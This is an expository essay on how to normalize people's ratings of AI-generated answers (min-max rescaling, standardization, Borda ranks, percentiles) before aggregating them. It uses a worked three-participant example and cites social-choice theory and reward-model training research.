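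Börgers and Choo then impose three axioms on such exchange rates. Under separability, the rate between P and Q depends only on their own preferences, so neither can gain weight by disagreeing with everyone else. Invariance applies when one person ranks an option between two others and nobody else cares which of the three comes about. If that person moves the middle option closer to either of the others, the exchange rate must stay the same. By moving one option at a time, we can turn any preferences into any others, so a person's weight cannot depend on what they prefer. The third axiom, anonymity, makes the weights equal.

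The range is special because it depends only on a person's highest and lowest ratings. If we rescale by a quantity that also depends on the middle ratings, moving a middle option changes how much the difference between that person's best and worst outcomes counts relative to other people's. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, uses closely related axioms and asks which of them introduces comparisons between people. Dhillon concludes that all of them are needed, but would pick anonymity if forced to name one, because it rules out scaling different individuals differently.

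Börgers and Choo present their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, and set aside whether anyone ought to choose that way. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, offer an ethical axiom instead. If two people have opposite but equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, impartiality requires society to be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. P's preference for B over C has a strength of 0.70, because getting B instead of C is worth as much to P as a 70-percentage-point rise in the chance of getting A instead of C.

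The proof adds one step to Harsanyi's theorem. If one person gains exactly as much 0-to-1 utility as another loses, and the weighted sum stays the same, the two must have equal weights. Karni and Weymark show that for every pair of people, some pair of lotteries meets these conditions, so all the weights are equal. Unlike Börgers and Choo, they need to consider only the preferences people actually have, not how the planner would respond to different ones.

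### Do ratings of AI answers meet the assumptions?

The theorems require more options than a typical rating study provides. According to the 2010 commentary, Dhillon and Mertens require at least three people and five options. Börgers and Choo assume at least three people, no two with the same preferences, and more than six times as many options as people, which means at least 19 answers for P, Q and R. Karni and Weymark assume that each person prefers one lottery to another when everyone else is indifferent between the two. This is possible only if there are more options than people. P, Q and R meet this condition with their four answers, but they would not if a fourth participant joined.

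Rating studies usually have far more participants than answers, as CoVal did. Min-max rescaling may still be a good rule when the theorems' assumptions fail, but the theorems no longer single it out. Börgers and Choo note that if a planner's choices reveal no exchange rate between two people, their approach implies nothing about those people's relative weights.

A defender could reply that the real options are all the answers a model might give, which vastly outnumber the participants. But then the best and worst answers in the formula should come from that larger set, not from the four on the screen. The labels "Terrible" and "Perfect" on the PRISM slider may already refer to that set. If P, Q and R had used such a slider and taken the labels to mean the worst and best possible answers, their raw ratings divided by 100 would already run from 0 to 1 over the full set. Relative utilitarianism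 would then choose A, the winner of the raw totals. Using the full set also assumes that a best possible answer exists. Fleurbaey and Zuber object that in economics there is often no best outcome, since a person could always have more income.

All the theorems also assume preferences over lotteries, which a slider doesn't measure. P's rating of 70 for B may not match P's choices among gambles. Suppose P considers B exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. Then B's utility for P is 0.50, its total falls to 1.50, and C wins with 1.60. Researchers could ask participants about such gambles. They resemble the real choice between two language models, because a model usually picks its answers partly at random, so choosing a model means choosing a lottery over answers.

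### Other rules that treat everyone alike

Min-max rescaling looks fair partly because it applies the same formula to everyone. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Fleurbaey and Zuber list among the critics, objected in 1970 that other formulas are equally symmetric. For example, we could set everyone's worst option to 0 and then scale each person's utilities to sum to 1. The divisors for P, Q and R would then be 172, 41 and 42. B still wins, but each of Q's points counts about 4.2 times as much as one of P's, compared with 5 times under min-max rescaling.

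Research on voting and on dividing goods often assumes that each person's utilities sum to 1. If an analyst divides each participant's original ratings by their sum, without first setting the worst answer to 0, the divisors are 172, 201 and 202, and A wins with 0.98 to B's 0.90. All these rules are symmetric between participants, so symmetry alone can't justify choosing min-max.

The axiom about redundant options addresses part of the objection. Suppose a model produces B twice, and participants give the copy the same ratings as the original. Min-max divisors don't change. If we instead set each person's worst answer to 0 and make the utilities sum to 1, P's divisor rises from 172 to 242 and Q's from 41 to 51, so the repeated answer raises Q's influence per point from 4.2 to 4.7 times P's. Min-max rescaling therefore has a practical advantage when a model often repeats itself.

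Karni and Weymark's axiom is less help against Sen because its definition of equal strength already includes the 0-to-1 scale. If they measured strength in units of each person's standard deviation, the same proof would lead to standardization. They acknowledge that their measure is a normative judgment, and also say that probabilities are a natural way to measure strength and that expected utilities are easy to calculate. These are reasons to use utilities rather than, say, their square roots, but not to equalise ranges rather than standard deviations. To justify equal ranges, they appeal to the economist Lionel Robbins's ethical postulate that everyone should be treated as having an equal capacity for satisfaction.

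Critics object to this postulate when people's stakes obviously differ. Fleurbaey and Zuber report an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over a dollar. The rule gives winning the dollar a value of 1 for both. Defenders such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal reply that the rule doesn't imply the two enjoy the dollar equally, and that treating their best outcomes as equivalent is a matter of fairness. That reply suits an analyst who regards ratings as votes, but it doesn't help one who rescales ratings to measure how much people care.

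Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects seven reasons for putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. Three of them support unit-sum rules as much as min-max: the result no longer depends on the units people use, each person has something like one vote, and nobody can dominate by reporting enormous numbers. A slider with fixed ends already limits how large a number anyone can report. Two more reasons concern what the numbers mean: we may care about the share of their maximum possible happiness that people get, or we may interpret a utility as a person's certainty of liking something. The sixth, which Aziz calls somewhat "self-serving", is that without normalization, researchers can rarely prove that a method comes close to the highest possible total utility.

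Aziz's seventh reason avoids comparisons between people. C's min-max total is about 94% of the highest total, B's, so no answer can be more than about 6% better than C for all participants at once, with utilities measured from each person's worst answer. This holds even if we multiply anyone's utilities by a positive number. Aziz proposes this guarantee as a response to two criticisms of normalized welfare, that its results depend on a restrictive assumption and that adding utilities requires interpersonal comparisons. However, the guarantee is too weak to settle a disagreement between participants. Even though A has the lowest total, no answer is better than A for everyone, because A is P's favourite.

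### Faint preferences and single extreme ratings

Menton doesn't count the ballots of voters who score every candidate the same, because rescaling them would mean dividing by 0. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) likewise ignores a ballot that gives three candidates 2 points each. But if the voter gives one of them 3 points instead, the rule stretches that one-point difference to the full length of the scale, so a voter can go from no influence to as much as anyone else by changing one score by one point.

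If a fourth participant joined P, Q and R and rated one answer 51 and the other three 50, the answer rated 51 would win after rescaling. Even A would win, with 2.00 to B's 1.70. On a slider that hides its numbers, as PRISM's did, a one-point difference could easily be a slip of the hand.

Random error therefore has the most influence when it comes from people who care least. Suppose random error in placing the slider has a standard deviation of 3 points. Four ratings from a completely indifferent person will then span about 6 points on average, and the rule will stretch them to the full scale. An error of 3 points shifts P's rescaled ratings by about 0.03, but it can shift this person's by 0.5.

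One remedy is to set a minimum divisor. If the analyst never divides by less than 10, a participant who gives D 51 and everything else 50 adds only 0.10 to D, which leaves B ahead by 1.70 to 1.67. But the minimum also reduces the influence of people whose sincere ratings fall within a very narrow range. Data on how consistently people rate the same answer twice would help the analyst choose the minimum.

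A single unusual rating can set a person's divisor. If R had rated A at 45 instead of 40, A would still be R's least favourite, but R's divisor would fall from 20 to 15. B's total would drop to 1.53 and C's to 1.47, while D's would stay at 1.57, so D would win. R's rating of A, an answer that everyone except P ranks last, would have decided the contest between B and D.

In larger sets, a harsh rating usually reduces the participant's influence. Suppose someone rates nineteen answers from 60 to 70 and gives a twentieth, which is offensive, a 0. Their divisor rises from 10 to 70, so their pull on any pair of the other nineteen falls to a seventh of what it was. People who rate more answers have more chances to encounter such an extreme. This is one reason min-max rescaling is harder to defend when participants rate different answers. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves an impossibility result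 about rescaling each person's ratings separately in that setting. An analyst could ignore each participant's highest and lowest ratings when calculating the divisor, but some rescaled ratings would then fall outside 0 to 1, and a participant's pull between their best and worst answers could exceed 1.

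## Standardization and the claim that equal variance gives an equal say

Min-max rescaling takes a participant's divisor from two ratings, the highest and the lowest. Standardization uses all of them. The analyst subtracts the participant's mean rating $\mu_i$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how far the ratings typically lie from their mean. For a participant who rates *k* answers,

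$$z_{ia} = \frac{r_{ia} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_a (r_{ia} - \mu_i)^2}$$

The results are z-scores, and everyone's z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. P's mean rating is 43, and P's four ratings differ from it by 57, 27, -43 and -41 points. The squares of these differences average 1,877, and P's divisor is the square root of that, 43.3. Q's is 7.08 and R's is 7.12. The totals below come from unrounded scores.

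| Participant | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.32 | 0.62 | -0.99 | -0.95 |
| Q | -1.45 | -0.04 | 1.38 | 0.11 |
| R | -1.47 | -0.07 | 0.21 | 1.33 |
| Total | -1.61 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Under standardization, C wins by a small margin. P prefers B to C by 70 points, while Q and R together prefer C by 12, so C moves ahead once a point from Q or R counts more than about 5.8 times as much as a point from P. It counted 5 times as much under min-max rescaling and counts 6.1 times as much under standardization.

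Some statistical software divides by *k* - 1 instead of *k* inside the square root. For P, Q and R, this multiplies every divisor by about 1.15 and leaves their relative influence unchanged, but it shifts influence when some participants rate more answers than others. Standardization magnifies faint preferences as min-max rescaling does, so a fourth participant who gave A 51 and everything else 50 would again make A the winner, with a score of 0.13 to C's 0.02.

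### What standardization makes equal

Standardization does not give everyone the same pull between their best and worst answers. P's is 2.31, Q's is 2.82 and R's is 2.81. Instead, it equalizes the average squared pull over all pairs of answers. A person's z-scores sum to 0 and their squares sum to *k*, so

$$\sum_{a<b}(z_a - z_b)^2 = k\sum_a z_a^2 - \Big(\sum_a z_a\Big)^2 = k^2$$

With four answers, each participant's squared pulls on the six pairs add up to 16. P likes two answers and dislikes two, so P has a large pull on four of the pairs. Q and R each have one favourite, one least favourite and two answers near the middle, so each has a larger pull than P does on any pair, but only between their favourite and least favourite.

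Standardization always leaves a gap of at least 2 between a participant's highest and lowest ratings. Suppose the original ratings span *w* points. No rating is more than *w*/2 from the midpoint of that span, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most *w*²/4. The average squared distance from the mean is no larger, because the mean minimizes this average. The standard deviation is therefore at most *w*/2, and standardization divides *w* by it, which gives at least 2. The gap is exactly 2 when half the ratings lie at each end of the span, which requires an even number of answers.

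The same pull is at most $\sqrt{2k}$. The squares of all the z-scores sum to *k*, so the squares of the highest, *h*, and the lowest, *l*, sum to at most *k*. Since $(h - l)^2$ is never more than $2(h^2 + l^2)$, it is at most 2*k*. A participant reaches the maximum pull by rating one answer high, one low, and the rest exactly midway between them. The pull can therefore range from 2 to 2.83 for four answers and from 2 to 6.32 for twenty.

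Standardization gives an advantage to people who single out a few answers, provided those answers are the ones in contention. For example, two people each rate twenty answers. The first gives ten answers 100 and the other ten 0, for a standard deviation of 50. The second gives one answer 100, one answer 0 and eighteen answers 50, for a standard deviation of 15.8. If both rate the same answer 100 and the same other answer 0, the second person has a pull of 6.32 on that pair and the first has a pull of 2. But the first person has that pull of 2 on 100 of the 190 pairs, while the second has no pull on 153 of them.

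### A ballot that rewards middle ratings

*Standard-Score Voting System*, an excerpt from Merrill's 1988 book on elections with several candidates, proposes a voting rule based on z-scores. Voters rate each candidate from 0 to 100, the organizers convert each ballot to z-scores, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Merrill wanted a rule that would not push voters to the ends of the scale, as range voting does.

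His example is a voter who values four candidates at 100, 70, 50 and 0. The table gives the expected utility of two ballots under each rule, assuming all outcomes are equally likely, so that every pair of candidates is equally likely to tie for first place. Merrill notes that comparing figures between the two rules is meaningless.

| Ballot | Adding the ratings | Adding the z-scores |
|---|---|---|
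| Sincere: 100, 70, 50, 0 | 3,533 | 97.1 |
| Extreme: 100, 100, 0, 0 | 4,000 | 80.0 |

Each z-score figure is the figure beside it divided by the ballot's standard deviation, which is 36.4 for the sincere ballot and 50 for the extreme one. Exaggerating increases the voter's effect before this division by 13%, but it increases the standard deviation by 37%.

When all ties are equally likely, standardization makes a sincere ballot optimal for any utilities. Smith's formula for the effect of a ballot is then proportional to the covariance between the voter's ratings and utilities. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings turns the covariance into a correlation, multiplied by a number the voter can't change. No correlation exceeds 1, and a sincere ballot reaches 1, as does any ballot that shifts or stretches all the sincere ratings together. Merrill reports that Coleman derived an equivalent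 procedure in 1982 by looking directly for a way of counting votes that would make such ballots optimal.

Standardization keeps Q from losing influence by using a narrow part of the slider. Under raw totals, Q's sincere ratings had only 19% of the effect of Q's best ballot. Under standardization, the sincere ratings are Q's best ballot, and giving 100 to C and D and 0 to the others would have only 74% as much effect.

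The result depends on the assumption about ties. Suppose P learns that A has no chance of winning and lowers A's rating from 100 to 70. P's standard deviation falls from 43.3 to 34.5, which gives P more influence over the choice between B and C. B then beats C by 0.89 to 0.56, so P has gained by hiding a strong preference for A.

Habryka (2020), in *Comparing Utilities*, quotes Abram Demski as writing that variance normalization removes the incentive to misreport if all voters share the same beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so equalizing one equalizes the other.) Demski adds that the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned strongly against the method because voters' beliefs about an election differ a great deal in practice. Demski came to think that equalizing ranges was probably better. Quinn's objection is weaker for a typical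 rating study, because someone who sees four new answers, and nobody else's ratings of them, has little basis for guessing which two will be close. It would matter more if participants rated the same answers repeatedly or could see a running total.

### Giving moral theories an equal say

The fullest defence of equal variance comes from moral philosophy. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right could score each option under every theory, weight the scores by their confidence in each theory, and add them up. But like P, Q and R, moral theories have no common unit.

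*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) proposes choosing the units by a principle of equal say, under which two theories that a person is equally confident in should have equal influence on that person's decisions. The principle is meant to stop a theory from dominating merely because it assigns very high stakes to choices. In one of the paper's examples, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless it does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If the two theories assign the same value to saving a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

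Several statistics could serve as the thing to equalize. Ted Lockhart had proposed the range for moral theories. Andrew Sepielli objected that one could just as well use the distance from the mean to the maximum, and Sen's alternative to the 0-to-1 rule amounts to using the distance from the minimum to the mean. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord add variance and two averages of absolute differences. Applied to P, Q and R, the six statistics give these divisors and winners:

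| What the rule equalizes | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 20 | 20 | B |
| Maximum minus mean | 57 | 9.75 | 9.5 | C |
| Mean minus minimum | 43 | 10.25 | 10.5 | B |
| Standard deviation | 43.3 | 7.08 | 7.12 | C |
| Mean absolute difference between two answers | 61.3 | 10.2 | 10.3 | C |
| Mean absolute distance from the median | 42 | 5.25 | 5.5 | C |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the two rules that use the distance from the mean to the maximum or to the minimum, because these rules treat mirror-image ratings differently. Suppose one person rates nineteen answers 100 and one answer 0, and another rates nineteen answers 0 and one answer 100. The distance from the mean to the maximum is 5 for the first person and 95 for the second, so each of the first person's points counts nineteen times as much. Using the distance from the mean to the minimum reverses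 the advantage.

The range treats mirror images alike, but the three philosophers object that it gives too much influence to theories that sort almost everything into two groups. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident of a utilitarian theory on which the best and worst possible outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban were only 0.000001%. Equalizing the variance or either average of absolute differences reduces the influence of such two-group theories, but the philosophers find that intuitions about cases don't settle which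 of these statistics is best.

They therefore turn to formal arguments. One is that a theory that rates all options equally good has no effect on any decision, so a theory's influence could be measured as its distance from the nearest such theory. Take P's ratings as a point in four dimensions, (100, 70, 0, 2). The nearest point with four equal coordinates is (43, 43, 43, 43), at a straight-line distance of 86.6, which is twice P's standard deviation. In general, for $k$ ratings, the distance is $\sqrt{k}$ times the standard deviation. If everyone rates the same number of answers, equal distances mean equal variances.

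Other measures of distance lead to different normalizations. If we add up the absolute differences between coordinates, the same argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median. If we count only the largest difference, the distance is half the range, and the argument supports min-max rescaling. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct.

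Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that a person's vote decides an election when we know nothing about how the others will vote. If P gets slightly more weight in a large pool of ratings, the extra weight matters only when two answers are almost tied, and the chance that it decides between them is proportional to P's pull on that pair. Equalizing this chance across people means equalizing the mean absolute difference between each person's ratings of two answers. But P also has more to gain on some pairs than on others. The chance of deciding multiplied by what P would gain, measured in the same rescaled units, is proportional to the square of P's pull. Equalizing the average of these squares means equalizing variance.

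They find it more natural to include the gain than to leave it out, and they tentatively prefer variance because it is the only statistic that both arguments support. However, the argument from voting power, like Karni and Weymark's axiom, already assumes a unit for comparing people's gains, so a sceptic who prefers another divisor need not accept it.

### From theories to people

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concentrate on theories but expect their arguments to apply to people as well. The proofs also hold for people, because they depend only on the scores and the assumptions about ties and options, not on whether the scores come from a theory or a person.

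The principle of equal say is more convincing for people than for moral theories. The three philosophers consider the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. If Kantianism loses most decisions because little is at stake according to it, nobody has been treated unfairly, whereas a participant whose ratings hardly count might well have been.

Honesty is harder to guarantee with people than with moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) dismiss the problem of strategic voting because the decision-maker already knows how each theory ranks the options. An analyst knows only what participants report, so Merrill's result about sincere ballots and the assumption of equally likely ties it depends on matter for people in a way that they don't for theories.

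The case for equal say also depends on what an analyst wants the divisor to do. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord say one might equalize variance to discover how strong people's preferences really are, to limit the influence of people with enormously strong preferences, or to reach a fair agreement where there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. They think equal say is clearly relevant to the last two purposes but disagree with one another about whether it is relevant to the first. Analysts who regard ratings as votes can therefore appeal to equal say, but those who want to correct for differences in how people use the scale need evidence that people's preferences really have the same spread.

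### One divisor per prompt or one per participant

Participants usually rate answers to more than one prompt, so an analyst has to decide which ratings the standard deviation should cover. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call a normalization narrow if it is done separately for each decision and broad if it is done once across all the decisions someone might face. For rating data, narrow normalization divides a participant's ratings by a separate standard deviation for each prompt, while broad normalization uses one standard deviation for all of that participant's ratings.

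Suppose someone rates four recipes for lentil soup at 70, 71, 72 and 73, and four answers to a question about chest pain at 0, 10, 90 and 100. The standard deviations are 1.1 and 45.3. If the analyst standardizes each prompt separately, one point on the soup counts 40 times as much as one point on the chest pain. The gap between the best and worst recipes becomes 2.68, larger than the 2.21 between the best and worst medical answers. Dividing both sets of ratings by 32 instead gives gaps of 0.09 and 3.12, which preserves the much larger difference between the medical answers.

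Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the broad version mainly because a narrow normalization cannot represent the fact that a choice matters more to one theory than to another. Whether to tell a lie, for example, may be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian.

The divisor of 32 comes from averaging the variances of the two prompts and taking the square root. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, use the same kind of average. They trained simple agents in small grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem, where the agents chose between actions that two moral theories scored differently. In the basic version, an agent could let a runaway trolley hit some number of people or divert it into one bystander. For each theory, they calculated the variance of its scores for the actions available in each situation, then averaged over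 the situations the agent encountered. As the number of people on the track rose, the utilitarian preference for diverting the trolley gained influence. With a separate divisor for each situation, that preference would have had the same influence whether two people or two hundred were on the track.

The standard deviation of all of a participant's ratings includes differences between prompts as well as differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose someone rates two answers to an easy prompt 88 and 92, and two answers to a hard prompt 8 and 12. The standard deviation of all four ratings is about 40, but within each prompt it is only 2. Dividing by 40 instead of 2 would cut this person's influence to a twentieth because one prompt received better answers than the other, which has no bearing on which answer to either prompt is best.

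Narrow normalization can also produce cycles. With only two answers, standardization amounts to majority voting, as min-max rescaling does. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every narrow method has this problem, using an example with three theories. In the following version, ten participants replace the theories:

| Participants | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
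| Three people | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three people | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the analyst compares two answers at a time and standardizes the ratings separately for each pair, Y beats X by seven to three, Z beats Y by seven to three, and X beats Z by six to four. If the analyst instead calculates each person's divisor once from all three answers and uses it for every comparison, the order is Z, Y, X, so Z now beats X.

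Standardizing per prompt doesn't create a cycle if the analyst always uses the same set of answers to that prompt. A cycle can arise when the set changes, for instance because the analyst adds answers from a newer model or splits the data into pairs. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it can't reproduce the cycle and has to get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

The broad version is harder to use. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that people will often have little idea how an option compares with everything else they might face, but say they are looking for what makes a decision correct, not for a practical procedure. An analyst does need a procedure, and has to estimate each participant's average variance from their ratings. Ratings of answers to forty prompts give a reasonable estimate, but with only two prompts, one unusual topic could distort the participant's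 weight throughout the study.

### Repeated answers and irrelevant options

A collaborator of the three philosophers judged variance less favourably in the essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes their joint work and compares min-max rescaling with rules based on the mean, the variance and the mean difference. All of these methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives and can reward lying, but only min-max rescaling is unaffected when someone adds an exact copy of an existing option.

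Duplicating an answer can change the winner in the running example. Suppose the model produces C twice, and each participant rates the copy the same as the original. C is Q's favourite, so repeating it raises Q's standard deviation from 7.08 to 7.44. For R, C is close to the middle, so repeating it lowers R's standard deviation from 7.12 to 6.40. R prefers D and now has more influence than Q, so D wins with 0.51 to C's 0.42. Standardization therefore violates the axiom about redundant options that helps to single out relative utilitarianism. An analyst who uses it should remove near-duplicate answers before calculating divisors.

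A bigger worry, according to the essay, is that variance can depend on irrelevant distinctions between situations. Suppose the options are whole policies, each of which specifies what to do in every situation, and half of all situations are alike and call for the same choice. If we draw policies at random, that choice contributes a quarter of its own variance to the variance of the policies, because the situations' probability of one half is squared. If we then divide those situations into two equally common kinds by some irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, and let policies choose separately for each kind, the contribution drops to an eighth. The range doesn't change, since the best policy still makes the best choice in both kinds of situation and the worst policy still makes the worst.

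The same problem arises if we treat language models as policies and prompts as situations, since classifying prompts more finely can change how much each participant counts. A commenter on the essay pointed out that variance has the practical advantage that one can estimate it from a sample. Finding the range, by contrast, requires finding the best and worst of all possible policies.

Ecoffet and Lehman encountered the problem of irrelevant options in their experiments. In one version, the agent could also set off a "doomsday" that harmed a large number of people. Neither theory ever favoured this option, but adding it made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley in many cases. Doomsday raised the variance of the utilitarian theory more than that of the rival theory, which reduced utilitarianism's influence over the real choice. They note that one could remove doomsday because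 it is worse than another option under both theories, but that less obvious cases have no such simple remedy.

The garbled answer that all three participants rate 0 has a similar effect here. It lowers P's standard deviation slightly, to 42.4, but triples Q's and R's to about 21. B then wins with 1.76, A comes second with 1.52, and C falls from first to third with 0.68. Analysts should therefore leave attention checks out when they calculate the divisors.

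### Standardizing the scores of reward models

AI developers also standardize the scores of several reward models or criteria before combining them. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose among a language model's candidate answers when people are likely to disagree about them. One version of the method uses three reward models. Since these differ in scale and offset, the researchers standardize each reward model's scores for a prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

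They then combine the results with a formula that leans toward the least favourable reward model. If $V_m$ is the value that reward model *m* gives an answer after standardization, the combined value for *M* reward models is

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-\gamma V_m}\right)$$

A larger γ gives more weight to the lowest value. Subtracting the mean affects the choice here, unlike in a plain sum, because raising all of one reward model's values by a constant makes that model less likely to give the lowest one. Zou and colleagues compared their method with picking the answer that had the highest average score. By the combined judgment of the three reward models, the best variant did better on 296 of 500 prompts, equally well on 168 and worse on 36. This comparison covers the whole method, so we can't tell how much the standardization contributed. Also, if a reward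 model scores the candidates for one prompt almost equally, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the small differences.

The same issue arises in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method that samples several answers to a prompt and standardizes their rewards within that group. When developers have several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for format, they usually add them before standardizing. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies such training to a model that turns music into programs, explains that adding the rewards first can let those with the highest variance dominate the sum.

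*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward separately and then adds the results, whereas the usual order is to add the rewards first and then standardize the total. Suppose two answers are each graded on two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. Under the usual order, the other answer gets the same score whether it passes one test or both, because standardizing stretches either total to the same spread. If each reward is standardized first, passing both tests counts twice as much as passing one. In mathematics training, GDPO raised accuracy on a set of competition problems by up to 6.3% compared with GRPO.

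Liu and colleagues report that two other projects, Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-v3.2, stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Their developers wanted to reduce a bias related to question difficulty, which can arise when each question has its own divisor. When Liu and colleagues left out this division when training a model to use software tools, the model did as well on correctness as one trained with their own method, but it did not reliably learn the required format.

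## Ranks and pairwise comparisons: equal ballots without intensity

The rank transform keeps only the order of a participant's ratings and discards the distances between them, which standardization still uses. Each answer gets one point for every answer the participant rated below it, so four answers get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. An answer's Borda count is the sum of its points across participants.

| Participant | A | B | C | D |
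|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

D wins, although it came third under each of the other three rules. It also beats every other answer by two votes to one in pairwise comparisons.

Every participant who ranks four answers assigns the same four numbers, so everyone has one gap of 3 between two answers, two gaps of 2 and three of 1. The range, standard deviation and any other measure of spread are therefore the same for everyone, and analysts don't have to choose which one to equalize. Ranks also remove differences in scale use that no offset or divisor can correct. Someone who places all the good answers close together near the top of the slider but spreads out the bad ones produces the same ranking as someone who orders the answers the same way but spaces them evenly.

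Ranks remove the dispute, but they also remove any difference between a large preference and a small one. P rates A 30 points above B and D 2 points above C, and each gap is worth one point. Suppose Q had rated B at 51 and D at 50, the reverse of the actual ratings. One point would move from D to B, and B, C and D would tie with 5 points each. Q's one-point rating difference would count as much as P's 30-point one. The change would also leave no answer that beats all the others, because B would now beat D, D would beat C, and C would beat B, each by two votes to one.

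The Borda count replaces the distance between two answers' ratings with the number of answers ranked between them. Suppose the model also produces three weaker versions of A, which P rates between B and D, and which Q and R rate below A. Each version adds a point to B from all three participants, but a point to D only from Q and R. B then wins with 13 points to D's 12. The Borda count therefore also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so an analyst who uses it should watch for clusters of similar answers.

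### Exaggerating and reordering

Q gains nothing under this rule by rating C at 100 and A at 0, because the order stays the same. But Q, who prefers C to D, can gain by moving D from second place to last, behind B and A. B and C would then tie for first with 5 points each. If a coin toss breaks the tie, Q gets an answer worth 55 on average by Q's own ratings, compared with 51 for D, which wins if Q ranks honestly.

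A different way of counting removes this incentive too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that chooses between two options on each query, and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. One of the paper's rules holds a separate vote on each query and counts only which option each person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule. The result depends on keeping the votes separate. If an analyst combines them into one score per answer, Q's vote on B against D also affects whether D finishes ahead of C, which gives Q a reason to lie about B and D.

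### Ties and percentiles

When a participant rates two answers alike, the answers split the points for their places equally. Someone who rates everything 50 gives each answer 1.5 points, so the rank transform needs no exception for people whose ratings have no spread. The transform also limits the influence of a fourth participant who rates A at 51 and everything else at 50. This person gives A 3 points and the others 1 each, and D still wins, with 7 points to 6 for A and C. Under min-max rescaling and standardization, the same ratings made A the winner.

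However, exact ties are rare on a long slider, so ranks turn many accidental differences into whole points. An analyst could treat ratings within 2 points on the slider as tied. In the example, P would then be indifferent between C and D, Q between B and D, and R between B and C, and B, C and D would tie with 5 points each. D's entire lead came from three small gaps that could each have been accidental.

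With many ratings per person, analysts usually express ranks as percentiles. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, had five trained annotators score 113,898 AI-written critiques of edited images for logic, accuracy and usefulness, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They dropped one annotator, who gave mostly high scores with hardly any variation, and converted the scores of the other four separately. If annotator *i* gave $N_i$ scores, a score of *x* becomes

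$$P_i(x) = \frac{(\text{number of scores below } x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{number of scores equal to } x)}{N_i}$$

Suppose 10% of a generous annotator's scores for the critiques are 3s, 30% are 4s and 60% are 5s. The 3s become 0.05, the 4s 0.25 and the 5s 0.70. For a strict annotator whose scores are 3s for 60% of the critiques, 4s for 30% and 5s for 10%, the values are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. A 4 from the strict annotator therefore counts for more than a 5 from the generous one.

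The researchers then averaged the percentiles and applied the probit function, which turns a percentile into the matching point on a normal curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Because they applied it after averaging, it can't change the order of the critiques, but it widens the gaps near both ends. They trained a reward model on the resulting numbers.

They avoided z-scores because the raw scores were not normally distributed, which they say violates an assumption of standardization. Z-scores can be calculated for any ratings that vary, but without normality they can't be read as positions among a person's ratings. A 5 is 0.75 standard deviations above the mean for the generous annotator and 2.24 for the strict one, and the generous annotator cannot give a higher rating.

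Percentiles are also safer with annotators whose scores hardly vary. Suppose someone gives a 5 to 98% of the critiques and a 4 to the rest. Standardization puts the two scores 7.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 for someone who uses them equally often. The percentile gap is 0.5 for both. In tests that left out one annotator at a time, Chen, Xu and colleagues found that percentiles did slightly better than raw averages or z-scores. Their annotators were experts judging quality against set criteria, so agreement with the others was a sensible test. It would be a less sensible test for participants who want different things from an answer.

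### Reward models and the Borda count

Developers who record only which of two answers a person prefers work with ranks from the start. If P, Q and R each compare all six pairs, D wins 6 of its 9 comparisons, C wins 5, B wins 4 and A wins 3. These win totals equal the Borda counts, and CoVal's averaged rank positions are the same counts on a different scale.

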